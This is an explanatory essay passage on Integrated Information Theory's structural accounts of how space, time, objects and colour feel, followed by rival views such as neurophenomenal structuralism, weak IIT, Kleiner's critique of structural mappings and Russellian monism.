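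Haun and Tononi also consider milder losses. If only the largest distinction were missing, a person would still experience extended spots but would not feel that they belonged to a single space. They liken this to an agnosia, a disorder in which someone perceives the parts of a thing but fails to recognize the whole. If only the smallest distinctions were missing, the person would still experience space, but in less detail.

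These cases explain why the theory requires so much structure to account for an experience as plain as seeing a blank wall. However, they are thought experiments, and nobody has reported what it is like to experience only the points and the whole.

### Bright patches and attention

A blank field is a special case, so Haun and Tononi switched on units C, D, E and F to imitate a bright patch. The same mechanisms still specified distinctions, but the strengths of their relations changed. CDEF's relations with the smaller distinctions within it mostly became stronger, and its relations with the larger distinctions that contain it became weaker. In spatial terms, the region of the patch became more salient and its location less so.

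Haun and Tononi read this as a patch standing out from a space that remains intact, but both parts of that reading are questionable. The number of distinctions that extend up or down fell from 117 to 75, which is a big drop if the space is supposed to stay much as it was. It is also not obvious that a star's location becomes less salient when the star lights up. Haun and Tononi note that such effects depend strongly on the rule that determines when units switch on, and that stronger connections among active units could raise the values instead.

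To imitate attention, they left all units off and made C, D, E and F slightly more responsive by lowering the constant in the activation formula from 0.25 to 0.225. This is a simple model of the stronger responses neuroscientists observe in cells that represent an attended part of the visual field. The change strengthened many relations, especially those involving CDEF, CDE and DEF, and 112 distinctions remained extended. The match with experience is closer here, because attending to part of the sky highlights it without seeming to disturb the rest.

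The exercise also shows that attention is imprecise. Making four units more responsive affects CDEF, but also CDE, DEF, CD, DE, EF, CE, DF, the four single units, and everything related to them. Introspection therefore picks out whole groups of distinctions, which Haun and Tononi call compound distinctions. They argue that if individual distinctions are extended, such groups must be too. But a person can check only the groups, so they describe the claim that the match continues down to each distinction and relation as an inference to the best explanation.

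The theory requires considerably more distinctions in experience than anyone can check by introspection. A row of eight units has only 36 unbroken runs, so at least 97 of the 133 mechanisms must have gaps. Some of these, such as BDE and CDF, have their causes and effects over the same units as CDE. If every distinction corresponds to something in the experience, several phenomenal distinctions should share the place CDE, but introspection reveals only one spot there.

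Early experimental psychology ran into a related difficulty when Edward Titchener tried to list the elementary sensations in the 1890s and arrived at about 44,000. Haun and Tononi think his hope of isolating the atoms of experience by introspection was probably misconceived. They would rather use introspection to establish a rough match, then alter the substrate by electrical stimulation or other means and see whether the experience changes as the theory predicts.

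### From a line to a plane

People see a field that spreads out in at least two dimensions, and the cortex is a sheet, so the account has to work for a plane. Haun and Tononi simulated a flat grid of hexagonal cells, each connected to itself and its six neighbours. Unfolding the whole grid would have taken too much computation, so they examined a small corner and a sample of the distinctions in it. They found the same pattern there. Causes and effects covered similar patches of units, and the relations satisfied inclusion, connection and fusion.

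On this account, a plane differs from a line in how many spots have to overlap. One can cover a line with short pieces of tape so that no point lies under more than two of them, but covering a floor with small overlapping tiles always leaves some point under at least three. The Lebesgue covering dimension of a space is this minimum number of overlapping pieces minus one. Haun and Tononi adapt the definition to distinctions, which gives an ideal line dimension 1 and an ideal hexagonal grid dimension 2.

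The simulated line, however, has dimension 2. It specifies distinctions over units that are not quite adjacent, such as B with D, which give the structure some width, like that of a long, flat ribbon. By the same reasoning, the hexagonal grid probably has dimension 3, like a sheet with some thickness. If an experience has every property of its cause-effect structure, the thickness should be part of how the visual field feels. Haun and Tononi do not say what the thickness would correspond to in experience, and they leave open whether the space people see has two dimensions, three or something in between.

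### Why not the wiring, or the world?

Haun and Tononi use a dream about a starry sky to challenge a seemingly easier explanation of why space feels spatial, which is that the brain represents the outside world and experience takes its layout from that world. The dreamt sky feels extended even though the sleeper is cut off from the environment. The environment may explain how the brain came to be wired as it is, but they want to know what the feeling consists in now.

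Another idea is that the pattern of activity in a visual area is itself the experience of space. Researchers can tell from such a pattern whether a person is looking at something on the left or the right. But they could tell this equally well from the retina or a digital camera's sensor. They also bring their own understanding of space to the task, because they already know which cell corresponds to which place.

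In the twentieth century, the Gestalt psychologists proposed that forms in experience match electric fields in the brain, which are spread out in space. According to Haun and Tononi, this proposal relies on the extendedness of physical space instead of explaining how extendedness feels.

Two stars that look close together activate cells only a few connections apart in a grid. Haun and Tononi argue that this wiring does not account for the distances we see, because no cell or connection stands for the fact that point A is two places from point C and six from point G. Cells higher up in the visual system respond to larger areas, but there are too few to stand for every distance. In the cause-effect structure, each distance has its own distinctions and relations.

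A sceptic could say that the structure contains no extra information, since anyone who knows the wiring, the rule the units follow and their current state can work it all out. IIT's proponents accept this, but hold that the distances must exist as such, because they do in the experience. Finding the cause-effect structure a better candidate than the grid therefore depends on accepting IIT's view of what exists.

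Another worry is that inclusion, connection and fusion also hold among things that don't feel spatial, such as price ranges. The range from 10 to 30 dollars includes the range from 10 to 20, and it overlaps the range from 20 to 40 to form a larger range from 10 to 40. A defender of IIT can reply that price ranges are not irreducible causes and effects that one system specifies all at once. Haun and Tononi draw the same contrast with the mathematics of parts and wholes, which treats every possible part as equally real, whereas they admit only irreducible ones. This answers the price example, but it doesn't show that a causal structure with these relations has to feel like space.

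### What the account leaves open

Brain damage offers some support for the idea that cortical grids are the substrate of spatial experience. For people who lose the visual cortex on one side, half of the visual field is typically absent rather than dark. The space they can imagine also shrinks. This fits IIT well, since according to the theory a destroyed grid specifies no spots, but any theory that places visual experience in the visual cortex would predict something similar. Altering the connections within a grid while leaving its activity unchanged would be a more specific test.

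Haun and Tononi distinguish grids from mere maps. Some groups of cells in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, preserve the layout of the retina, but their relay cells do not connect with their neighbours. Such a map can pass on spatial information without specifying an extended structure. IIT predicts that the experience of space would cease if lateral connections in the cortex stopped working while its cells kept firing.

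The simulation has important gaps. Haun and Tononi did not compute Φ or show that the grid is a complex. They may not have needed to if the line is a sample from a much larger grid that belongs to a complex. But then the line's structure is a fragment worked out in isolation, and its distinctions might change once the rest of the grid was included. They also chose the connection strengths and the activation rule to give an especially clear structure, though they report that other choices did not change the results qualitatively.

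The account does not cover depth or the feeling of looking out from somewhere. Haun and Tononi suggest that grids for the body and for movement could supply a centre through their relations to the middle of visual space, but they did not model this. They also cannot isolate space from other contents of experience, because nobody sees an expanse without colour or brightness, or attends to a spot without thinking of it as a spot. Some of what people report about space may therefore belong to those other contents.

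### Is visual experience as rich as the theory requires?

If IIT is right, someone gazing at a blank canvas experiences a vast number of spots and relations all at once. Many researchers think visual experience is much sparser and its apparent richness is an illusion. People often miss large changes between two pictures if a brief blank separates them. Vision is also sharpest in a small central area, although the whole scene seems clear. According to this view, people mostly experience a summary, such as "a street with parked cars", and pick up details when they need them. The details seem to be there all along because people find them wherever they look.

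Haun and Tononi (2025), in *The unfathomable richness of seeing*, argue that even the sparsest visual experience rests on an immensely rich spatial field. They distinguish three levels of seeing: recognizing objects and scenes, grouping features together, and the spatial field of spots. On their account, to see a car, one must see the groups of edges and surfaces that make it up, and to see these as groups, one must see them laid out in space. They conclude that people see much that they cannot use, report or remember.

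The argument depends on what "see" means at each level. A defender of the sparse view can agree that the brain must process edges to recognize a car, but deny that the person experiences all those edges. The step to the spatial field is harder to reject, because seeing two dots as a pair without seeing them somewhere is hard to imagine. But seeing two dots somewhere might not require experiencing every other place. Haun and Tononi can answer that a location consists of relations to other spots, so a dot with no surrounding spots would have no location. This answer relies on their own analysis of location, so someone who rejects the analysis has no reason to accept the answer.

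The philosopher Helen Yetter Chappell argues in *Low Res Consciousness* that experiences could be much sparser than one might suppose. In one of her examples, someone experiences objects as spatially related to one another, but not in any particular way. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, which defends IIT, describes connection, fusion and the other relations as true of every conceivable spatial experience. The two claims can't both be right, because a dense field of spots would put any two objects a definite distance apart. But Yetter Chappell's argument is about possible minds, so human vision could still be rich.

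Experiments have not settled whether people experience more of what they see than they can report. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling briefly showed people twelve letters in three rows. They could name only about four. But when a tone just after the letters vanished indicated which row to report, they could name most of that row, whichever it was. They evidently took in more than they could report. They may still not have experienced all twelve letters in detail, because the tone may have brought into consciousness something that the brain had stored unconsciously.

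The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like, from access consciousness, which is whatever is available for reasoning and report. He holds that phenomenal consciousness is richer. According to *From structure to experience*, it is still contested whether experiments can separate the two.

The argument from poor peripheral vision is easier to test. *What is visible across the visual field?* (Haun, 2021) used a detailed model of human vision to estimate how much colour and sharpness remains visible away from the centre of gaze. It found no large qualitative difference between centre and periphery, apart from the periphery's coarser scale. So the colourful, sharp appearance of a whole scene need not be a mistake. This removes one argument for the illusion, but it doesn't show that people experience every spot.

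Introspection is of limited help, because checking whether a spot was there before one attended to it requires attending to it. A computer can store a blank screen as a single instruction, "zero everywhere", and calculate the distance between any two points on request. Someone whose brain worked like this would find a spot and a distance each time they looked for one, as Haun and Tononi do. Haun and Tononi think the better explanation is that the whole field is present throughout, as it seems to be. IIT depends on this, because if the spots appeared only when someone looked for them, most of the grid's distinctions and relations would match nothing in the experience, and the experience could not be identical to the structure.

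## The extension to time, objects and colour

If the explanatory identity holds, the method that Haun and Tononi used for space must also work for the flow of a tune, the look of a face and the redness of red. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso and colleagues compare this task to chemistry, which explains an endless variety of substances by a limited set of elements and the ways they bond. Each kind of quality would have its own building blocks, with a "signature" that determines how they bind. The accounts of space, time, objects and colour are at very different stages of development.

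| Quality | Building blocks | Signature | Proposed substrate | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Spots | Reflexivity | Grid with equal connections both ways | Small simulations |
| Time | Moments | Directedness | Grid with stronger connections one way | Small simulation |
| Objects | Configurations and concepts | Hierarchy | Tree-like network | In preparation |
| Colour, pitch and other narrow qualia | Unknown | Unknown | Small, tightly connected groups | Conjecture |

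### Moments and the feeling of flow

Beethoven's Fifth Symphony opens with three short notes and a long one. When the fourth note sounds, the first three are still present in the listener's experience, but they seem to be slipping away. William James popularized the term "specious present" for this short span of experienced time. Estimates of its length mostly range from a few hundred milliseconds to three seconds.

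Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024), in *Why does time feel the way it does?*, divide this stretch into moments. A moment can be a single note, a pause, two notes with the pause between them, or the whole present. Unlike a spot, a moment points away from itself, from the "now" towards the "then", which they call directedness. Moments include one another, connect and fuse as spots do, but in an order, so one moment always comes before the other when two are connected.

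Their model is a row of seven units, A to G. D and G are on, which stands for two notes with silence around them. Each unit has a connection of strength 0.6 to one neighbour, 0.1 to the other and 0.3 to itself. The strong connections run from G, the "now" end, towards A, the "then" end. A network like this is a directed grid. Of its 127 possible mechanisms, 79 specify a distinction, and these four show the pattern:

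| Mechanism | Units in its cause | Units in its effect |
|---|---|---|
| CDE | D, E | C, D |
| BCDE | C, D, E | B, C, D |
| CDEF | D, E, F | C, D, E |
| BCDEF | C, D, E, F | B, C, D, E |

Each cause lies one step nearer the now than its matching effect, and this offset is the causal counterpart of directedness. CDEF and BCDE connect over CDE. CDEF is the later moment because its effect covers the same units as the cause of BCDE, while the effect of BCDE shares only D with the cause of CDEF. The two fuse into BCDEF, which includes CDEF through its cause and BCDE through its effect.

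The match has the same weakness as the one for space. Comolatti and colleagues concentrate on the distinctions that come from unbroken runs of units, which make up fewer than a third of the 79. More than 50 others have no obvious counterpart in the experience of a tune. Haun and Tononi compared their network for space with a scrambled one, but Comolatti and colleagues report no such comparison.

### A present that takes almost no time

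In this model, the flow of time is a structure that exists all at once. A chain of units outside the complex receives sounds from the ear and passes them along step by step. Each unit in the grid takes on the state of the unit below it in the chain. The grid's own connections quickly adjust to reinforce its current state, but they don't carry the sounds along. If each state lasts about 30 milliseconds, seven units hold a trace of the last 210 milliseconds, and the grid specifies the whole felt present from one 30-millisecond state.

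The new account answers an earlier criticism. In *Time consciousness*, Kent and Wittmann (2021) pointed out that IIT's proponents had estimated that an experience lasts about 100 milliseconds, shorter than most estimates of the felt present, and had treated it as an instant without duration. The new account separates how long a state lasts from how long the present feels. A three-second present would take a row of about 100 units at 30 milliseconds each. Comolatti and colleagues therefore predict that longer grids support longer presents.

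Some philosophers hold that an experience of half a second of music must itself last half a second. Others think experience is a series of snapshots, like the frames of a film. IIT is closer to the snapshot view, except that each snapshot contains a felt succession. The same note would therefore occur in seven consecutive experiences, each time a little further from the now. The listener would not hear it seven times, because each experience contains it only once.

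It is less clear why this structure should feel like time passing. In everyday life causes come before their effects, but in the model each moment has its cause on the side of the now and its effect on the side of the then. Comolatti and colleagues explain that felt time runs "backward", from the now into the past. A sceptic could accept that the structure has a direction but still ask why it should feel like slipping into the past rather than moving towards what comes next. We cannot settle this by looking at which end sounds arrive at, because the chain that delivers them is outside the complex. Comolatti and colleagues suggest that the now end has denser connections to areas that drive action, which would make the now stand out, but the model does not include those areas.

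### How a directed grid can belong to a complex

A chain in which influence runs strictly one way has no integrated information. A directed grid avoids this because each unit also has a weak connection back to the neighbour that strongly influences it.

The activation rule shows how weak this is. If we ignore the sensory input, a unit in the middle of the row keeps its present state with probability 0.73. Replacing the strong connection from its neighbour with noise lowers that probability to 0.59, but replacing the weak one lowers it only to 0.71. The weak connections make the grid irreducible in principle, but they are also the obvious place to cut it, so a smaller, more tightly connected set of units might easily have more integrated information.

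A one-way chain in the cortex might also belong to a complex if other cells carried its influence back to the start. The ring of six copying units in IIT 4.0 has only one-way connections, but it is a complex because the ring closes. The return route could not be too sparse or indirect, since Tononi and Boly expect the main complex to exclude loops that leave it and come back.

Comolatti and colleagues assume that their grid belongs to a larger complex and work out its distinctions on that basis, without calculating whether it is a complex or part of one. They do not know where in the brain such grids are, or whether any exist, but they suggest looking in the auditory cortex. For space, by contrast, anatomists had described suitable grids long before IIT's account of space relied on them.

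### Objects as particulars and types

Someone who cannot read sees the curves of an "S", but a reader also sees the letter as an instance of a type that includes S's in other fonts and handwriting. Grasso and colleagues call the arrangement of features a configuration and the type a concept. On their account, an object is a configuration bound to a concept.

Proponents of the theory expect the substrate of experienced objects to be a network that branches like a tree. Units near the bottom respond to simple features such as edges. Above them, some units act roughly like an "and", switching on when several features occur together, and would specify configurations. Others act like an "or", switching on when any one of several configurations occurs, and would specify concepts. The visual pathway along the underside of the brain seems to be organized this way, with cells at its upper levels that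 respond to faces. In the cortex, the trees would run through stacked grids, which would tie each object to a place in space.

An "or" unit connects the S on the page to all the versions of S that are not there. Tononi and Boly think these alternatives contribute to the experience, just as a spot feels "here" only because there are other places. They also suggest that an "A" could not feel like a letter without a wider hierarchy that includes the other letters. In IIT, absent alternatives can contribute to an experience because units that are off still have causal power.

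Some patients with damage to high-level visual areas can copy a drawing accurately without recognizing what they have drawn. Tononi and Boly take this as a sign that a person can lose the concept but keep the features. This is weak evidence for IIT in particular, since anyone who thinks those areas handle recognition would expect the same. A critic might also say that learning to read changes what people can do with written marks, such as name them, but not how the marks look.

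Grasso and Tononi are still preparing the full account. Until they publish an unfolded structure for such a network, nobody can check whether its distinctions and relations match the experience of an object, even to the extent possible for space and time.

### Colour and the reversed method

Nobody can divide the redness of red into parts by introspection, so IIT's proponents want to study colour by first working out the cause-effect structure in the brain, then using it to learn what the experience consists of.

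Tononi and Boly sketch how the theory might account for colour. Some narrow columns of cells in the early visual cortex are colour-opponent: one colour excites them and a contrasting colour inhibits them. Tononi and Boly assume, for the sake of argument, that small groups of these columns are the substrate of hue. Each group, called a clique, has its own dense pattern of local connections, and there would be one at every point of the grid that specifies space. The sub-structure that a clique specifies is called a kernel. Cliques for sound or touch would be wired differently and so specify different kernels, while a change in a colour clique's state would change the hue.

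According to *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026), a kernel should account for the dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness, and for the fact that red feels closer to orange than to blue. Each hue should also have a kernel with a unique composition, so that swapping red and green would change the structure. Tononi and Boly insist that a hue is what it is because of the relations inside its kernel, not its position among the other hues.

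This makes the account hard to test. If researchers unfolded a set of kernels, they could compare the similarities among them with the similarities people report among colours. But a good match would only be evidence about relations between colours, whereas the theory locates redness in relations within one kernel. Two quite different families of kernels might produce the same pattern of similarities. A stronger test would be to alter a few connections inside a clique, predict from the kernel how the hue should change, and ask the person what they see.

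Tononi and Boly suggest that redness could have parts and still seem simple because of a limit on attention. In their account, attention works through connections from higher areas, which can make a chosen patch of a grid more responsive. They suspect that no such connections can single out a few cells within a clique, so people could attend to a red patch but never to part of its redness.

Pain would be a compound. In a burnt fingertip, the burning quality would correspond to a kernel, its location to part of a spatial structure, and its persistence to part of a temporal one. Its badness and the urge to pull away would correspond to concepts. Patients with pain asymbolia can tell painful stimuli from others but do not feel them as unpleasant, so these components seem to be separable. "Concept" here means whatever an "or"-like mechanism specifies, which need not involve thought, so the badness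 of pain could be a concept even in a newborn, who presumably suffers without any idea of badness. Tononi and Boly describe all this as conjecture and think a real account of pain would be premature.

### The inference to all quality

IIT's proponents hold that all quality is structure, including qualities that nobody has yet analysed. They call their reasoning "inference from a good explanation". They argue that if the identity explains space, time and objects well, it is reasonable to rely on it where introspection fails, and to conclude that red has a structure too. Grasso and colleagues propose seven criteria for judging whether the explanation is good enough.

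| Criterion | What it requires | What they offer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | It covers a wide range of facts. | Contents from space to emotion, and why consciousness fades in sleep |
| Synthesis | It brings unlike facts under common principles. | Every quality consists of distinctions and relations |
| Specificity | It derives precise properties. | Particular sizes, distances and durations |
| Self-consistency | Its terms keep their meaning from case to case. | The same procedure for every quality |
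| System consistency | It fits the rest of science. | Links from experience to brain anatomy |
| Simplicity | It needs few principles. | Five postulates and no special law for each quality |
| Scientific validation | It makes predictions that tests bear out. | Changed causal structure should mean changed experience |

The accounts do best on synthesis and self-consistency. Space and time feel alike in some ways and different in others, and a single change, from overlapping to displaced causes and effects, captures much of this. The accounts do less well on specificity, because both simulations produce many distinctions that match nothing people can report. Scope cannot yet count for much, because Grasso and colleagues include colour, pain and emotion in it, and the inference is supposed to establish whether the theory extends to these. They also ask readers to judge the accounts of space,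 time and objects as if they were complete.

Even if the theory succeeded in every case studied, the choice of cases would be a problem. *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* starts with space partly because space is open to introspection, and time came next for similar reasons. A quality is open to introspection in this sense because people can find parts and relations in it. Success with such qualities would therefore provide very little evidence about qualities in which people find no parts or relations. Space and time are also not independent successes, since the account of time reuses the relations from the account of space and adds a direction.

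IIT's proponents can use the argument about attention and cliques to reply that red may seem simple because its parts are too tightly connected for attention to pick them out. If so, people's failure to find parts in red is no evidence that the parts are missing. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks introspection proves that red is simple. But it shows only that a hidden structure is possible, and the proposed limit on attention is itself a conjecture about the brain.

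They can also deny that they are generalizing from two cases. According to the axiom of composition, every conceivable experience has a structure, and the postulates are supposed to account for experience without additional ingredients. If red were an exception, the theory would need a separate explanation for it. This appeal to simplicity has some force, but the axiom supports it less than it seems to. A scene can have a structure even if some qualities in it have none, just as a wall can be made of bricks that contain no smaller bricks. Tononi and Boly mention a purely olfactory experience as one that would lack space. If smells resist introspection as colours do, a person having only that experience might find no distinctions or relations in it, and the axiom would no longer be evident from introspection.

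The comparison with chemistry suggests a better defence. Water looks uniform, but people were right to infer that it has a hidden structure, because chemists could use that structure to predict how water would react. The equivalent for colour would be to take the wiring of a clique from anatomy, without adjusting it to fit what people say about colours, and derive from it the circle of hues or the effect of a small change in the wiring. Nobody has done this yet. Grasso and colleagues call their approach to narrow qualia "a proof of concept and an open research program", partly because unfolding systems still takes far too much computation.

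## Three rival views of what fixes the quality of experience

A person can accept that spots and moments describe how space and time feel and still doubt that an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure. Neurophenomenal structuralists think the brain mirrors the structure of experience, but they look for that structure in similarities rather than causal powers. Russellian monists think quality goes beyond any structure. Functionalists think quality depends on the roles a system's parts play in processing information and producing behaviour.

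### Quality as a place among other experiences

Most people find red more like orange than like green. From many such comparisons, researchers can build a colour space, in which the distance between two shades represents how different they look. In *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) argue that scientists identify an experience by its place in such a space, not by some quality it has on its own, and that the brain mirrors the structure of the space. They call this position neurophenomenal structuralism. In *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, Lyre (2022) turns it into a claim about what experiences are, on which the quality of seeing red consists in its relations to all other possible colour experiences.

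The philosopher Austen Clark, whom both papers follow, described orange as "a reddish yellow, equally similar to red as to yellow". If the structuralists are right, a full list of such relations would describe orange completely. A change in one part of the colour space would then affect every colour in it. People with red-green colour blindness would experience all colours differently from other people, as well as confusing red with green. Someone who could only ever experience one colour would not know which colour it was, or even that it was a colour.

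Lyre's case rests partly on how the senses work. A receptor in the eye passes only changes in its own activity to the brain, so the brain receives a pattern of differences. The same lukewarm water feels warm to a cooled hand and cool to a warmed one, and both sensations are accurate about the difference between hand and water. People can often tell two very similar blues apart when they see them side by side but not one after the other. Lyre also asks how some colours could be more alike than others if each were an intrinsic quality unrelated to the rest.

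Opponents can answer that red and orange may be alike because of what each is like in itself, just as two stones are alike in weight because of what each weighs. Comparisons would then reveal the qualities without constituting them. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that a believer in intrinsic qualities can accept that every experience has a unique place in the space and still deny that this place makes the experience what it is.

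Lyre describes his view as reductive and physicalist, so he does not treat experience as something added to the brain. But he maps several neural states to the same experience, because a brain can lose cells and reroute connections without any change in how colours look. IIT instead identifies each experience with one particular causal structure. Lyre's mapping also doesn't explain why any of these neural states is conscious. He leaves that to a general theory of consciousness, and thinks his account could fit several. IIT's postulates are supposed to explain both why a state is conscious and what the experience is like.

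### Looking for the colour circle in the brain

Fink and colleagues derive a test from their view. Many brain events accompany an experience without being its basis. They may occur slightly before or after it, or share a cause with it. A brain area that underlies colour experience should preserve the structure of colour space, so researchers can rule out areas that don't preserve it.

They illustrate the test with a 2009 brain-scanning study by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger, who showed people eight colours of equal lightness, evenly spaced around a ring in a standard colour space, and compared the patterns of activity in several visual areas. In area V4, the patterns formed a closed loop in which similar colours were neighbours. The patterns in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, did not form such a loop, although a computer could identify the colours better from V1 activity than from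 V4 activity. In an area that specializes in motion, the patterns were random. V4 again gave the best match in a later study with a different colour space.

Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is the best current candidate and that V1 probably processes colour before people experience it. They treat this as a comparison rather than a proof, because the match in V4 was imperfect and another area might match equally well. Different ways of measuring similarity also produce slightly different colour spaces, and it is unclear which is right.

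The result is awkward for Tononi and Boly's sketch of colour, which places the substrate of hue in the early visual cortex. They could reply that the study measured only activity, and that cells whose activity does not form a circle might still specify causal structures that do. Nobody can check this until someone unfolds the cause-effect structure of such a group of cells.

The similarities between activity patterns might also have no effect on later processing in the brain. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* gives the example of later stages that respond only to the strongest signal from a colour area. Orange would then differ from red as much as from blue, even if the area's patterns for orange and red were more alike. The paper therefore requires that later processing use the similarities.

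### Relations among experiences and relations within one

The neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya and his colleagues also start from similarity judgments. In their Qualia Structure programme, they ask people how alike two colours, sounds or other contents seem, and use the answers to map how experiences relate. Judging similarity is much easier for people than taking an experience apart by introspection. The method also works for smells and tastes, where the answers are harder to guess, such as whether most people would find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white.

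According to *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, a study in this programme collected judgments of more than ninety colours and then matched one person's colour structure to another's. A computer found the best match using only the distances within each structure, without being told that one person's red corresponds to the other's. The structures of people with typical colour vision largely agreed, and the method could also detect differences in people with atypical colour vision.

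Supporters of the programme often cite the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the mappings between them. The theorem implies that an object's relations to all other objects in its category determine it up to isomorphism. By analogy, we would know what red is if we had a complete map of its relations to other experiences. But the theorem does not distinguish between objects with the same form, so it does not close the isomorphism gap. Researchers in the programme accept that two experiences must have the same relations to be the same, but that having the same relations does not prove they are.

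The Qualia Structure programme and neurophenomenal structuralism describe an experience by how similar it is to other experiences, much as one could describe a piano chord by how similar it sounds to other chords. IIT's proponents describe the structure within a single experience, as one could describe a chord by its notes and the intervals between them. They expect the similarities between experiences to follow from this internal structure, and argue that their theory could therefore explain why these similarities hold, while similarity judgments only record them.

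The two approaches could disagree about someone who lost the ability to experience green. A structuralist would expect the remaining colours to change, because their places in the space would shift. On IIT, red would change only if the loss altered the causal structure that specifies red. In practice it might well do so, since cells that are off but could have been on also contribute to that structure. Both sides could then predict the same change for different reasons, and a test to distinguish them would have to measure which colours changed and by how much.

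### Keeping the explanations without the identity

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, recommend separating "strong" from "weak" IIT, a distinction that Pedro Mediano, Anil Seth and others introduced in 2022. Strong IIT identifies every experience, in any system, with the quantities the theory defines. Under weak IIT, researchers look only for explanatory correlates, which are features of brain activity that accompany a feature of experience and help explain it. These correlations need to hold only in the situations researchers have studied.

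IIT inspired experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record its electrical response. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, the response tends to stay local and uniform, while in conscious people it spreads and varies more. Barrett and colleagues consider this an important success but point out that it equally supports weak IIT, which makes fewer assumptions, and arguably some other theories. The evidence concerns whether someone is conscious, and does not show that any particular quality is identical to a causal structure.

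Barrett and colleagues credit IIT for its accounts of space and time, and say that no other major theory has produced anything comparable. In their simplified explanation of the account of space, cutting an unbroken run of units in two always severs a direct connection, whereas cutting a set of units at a gap does not, so sets with gaps contribute nothing of their own. In Haun and Tononi's simulation, however, most distinctions came from sets with gaps. A defender of strong IIT cannot ignore these extra distinctions, but someone who wants only an explanatory correlate can, and can still keep the useful comparison between overlapping spots and overlapping groups of cells.

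But weak IIT is also less ambitious. An explanatory correlate found in human brains gives little guidance about a very different system, and it does not explain why this structure should feel like anything. Supporters see this as appropriate caution, but it leaves unanswered what quality is.

### What a structural match can explain

Structuralists, and many others who study experience mathematically, assume that a structure-preserving mapping connects experience with the brain. In *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, Kleiner (2024) warns that this assumption lacks justification and explains less than it seems to.

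Such a mapping presupposes a structure on both sides. If researchers know only one structure, they can always define the other so that the mapping works, and the claim that a mapping exists becomes empty. Even when both structures are known, the mapping only pairs up their points. It does not show what the structure of experience would have been if the brain had been different, and most accounts of scientific explanation require that information. Kleiner compares the code of a computer game with the scene on the screen. The code determines the scene without resembling it, so something with a different form can completely explain a structure.

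Kleiner points out that IIT's mathematics does not make brain and experience isomorphic, although people sometimes describe the theory that way. The calculation that turns a network into a Φ-structure does not preserve the network's structure, and can produce far more parts than the network has. If brain and experience had to share a structure in the structuralists' sense, IIT would be false.

IIT's proponents call the Φ-structure itself physical, which would restore the isomorphism. Kleiner objects that this makes the claim trivial, because a theorist could declare any structure physical and then find that it matches. IIT's proponents can answer that they apply the same rules to every substrate rather than designing a new structure for each experience, and that those rules can produce a bad match, as they did for a scrambled network. This is a good answer as long as the rules stay fixed,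 but they have changed several times since 2004.

IIT does better than a bare mapping on Kleiner's standard for explanation. Its procedure gives a definite structure for each way of wiring a network, so it provides information about what would have been different if the wiring had changed. Kleiner objects that the theory includes no general method for translating a Φ-structure into a description of how something feels. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the "Rosetta Stone problem". Kleiner acknowledges that Haun and Tononi's work on space offers such a translation for one kind of experience, but there is none yet for colour.

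Kleiner also distinguishes using mathematical structure from being a structuralist. A structuralist claims that relations alone distinguish every experience from every other. This holds only if the space of experiences has no automorphism except the trivial one that leaves everything in place, since any other would exchange experiences without changing their relations. Most mathematical spaces scientists use have further automorphisms. A researcher can therefore describe colours by a space and still believe colours have intrinsic qualities. The best current models of colour space are very irregular, so they may have no such automorphisms, but that has to be established case by case.

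### Which structures belong to experience?

All these comparisons require knowing which structure an experience has, and mathematical descriptions can easily add structure that nobody experiences. In one standard method, researchers collect judgments of which colours are more alike and then place the colours in an ordinary geometric space. As Kleiner notes, this adds infinitely many points that match no colour in the experiment, and exact distances that nobody reported. People experience orange as closer to red than to blue, but not as a specific number of steps from red.

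Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, argue that earlier proposals set too low a standard. Those proposals required only that the points of a structure stand for qualities or other aspects of experience and that the structure obey its own mathematical axioms. If one set of distances between colours meets these conditions, so does the same set with every distance doubled. The conditions even allow incompatible structures, such as two different topologies (mathematical descriptions of which points lie close together) for any set of colours. One topology separates every colour from all the others, while another lumps the colours into two groups. Both can be chosen without knowing what the colours look like.

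Their own definition relies on variations, which are changes from one experience to another together with a record of which aspects replace which. A structure $S$ belongs to experience if there is some aspect $a$ of experience such that, for every variation $v$,

$$v \text{ changes } a \iff v \text{ does not preserve } S.$$

A variation that preserves the structure acts as an automorphism of it, so the definition identifies a structure by the variations that preserve it.

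Suppose someone sees a red, an orange and a blue patch, and the orange looks more like the red than like the blue. Replacing the red with pink preserves this ordering of similarities if the orange still looks more like the pink than like the blue. Swapping the roles of red and blue in the comparison does not preserve it. The ordering belongs to experience if the person feels a relative likeness that stays the same in cases like the replacement and changes in cases like the swap.

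Kleiner and Ludwig note that IIT's phenomenal distinctions could serve as the aspects in their definition. Inclusion between spots would then have a good chance of passing the test, because people notice whether a small region lies inside a larger one. In the simulated line, many distinctions share a place with others. These would pass only if something in how space feels changed exactly when they changed.

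### Quality that goes beyond structure

Physics describes an electron's mass and charge by what they do, such as how they affect the electron's response to a force. Bertrand Russell argued in the 1920s that physics therefore describes only relations, not what the related things are like in themselves. Russellian monists suggest that this intrinsic nature is experience, or something closely related to it. Their view gives consciousness a place in the physical world without making it an extra substance or a mere by-product. It also explains why a complete physical description seems to leave out the quality of experience.

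Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, gives an argument that supports this picture. Suppose a visual experience is just a spread of colours over a flat field. Two numbers between −1 and 1 give each location, and three more give its colour on a red-green, a blue-yellow and a brightness axis. With $A$ for the range from −1 to 1, the whole experience is a function

$$f: A^2 \to A^3.$$

The same function could describe sounds spread over a field. Even if we know that the three numbers describe colour, (1, 0, 1) stands for a pure red if the red axis comes first and for a pure blue if the blue axis does. Labelling the axes would settle which colour is meant, but "redness" is not a structural term.

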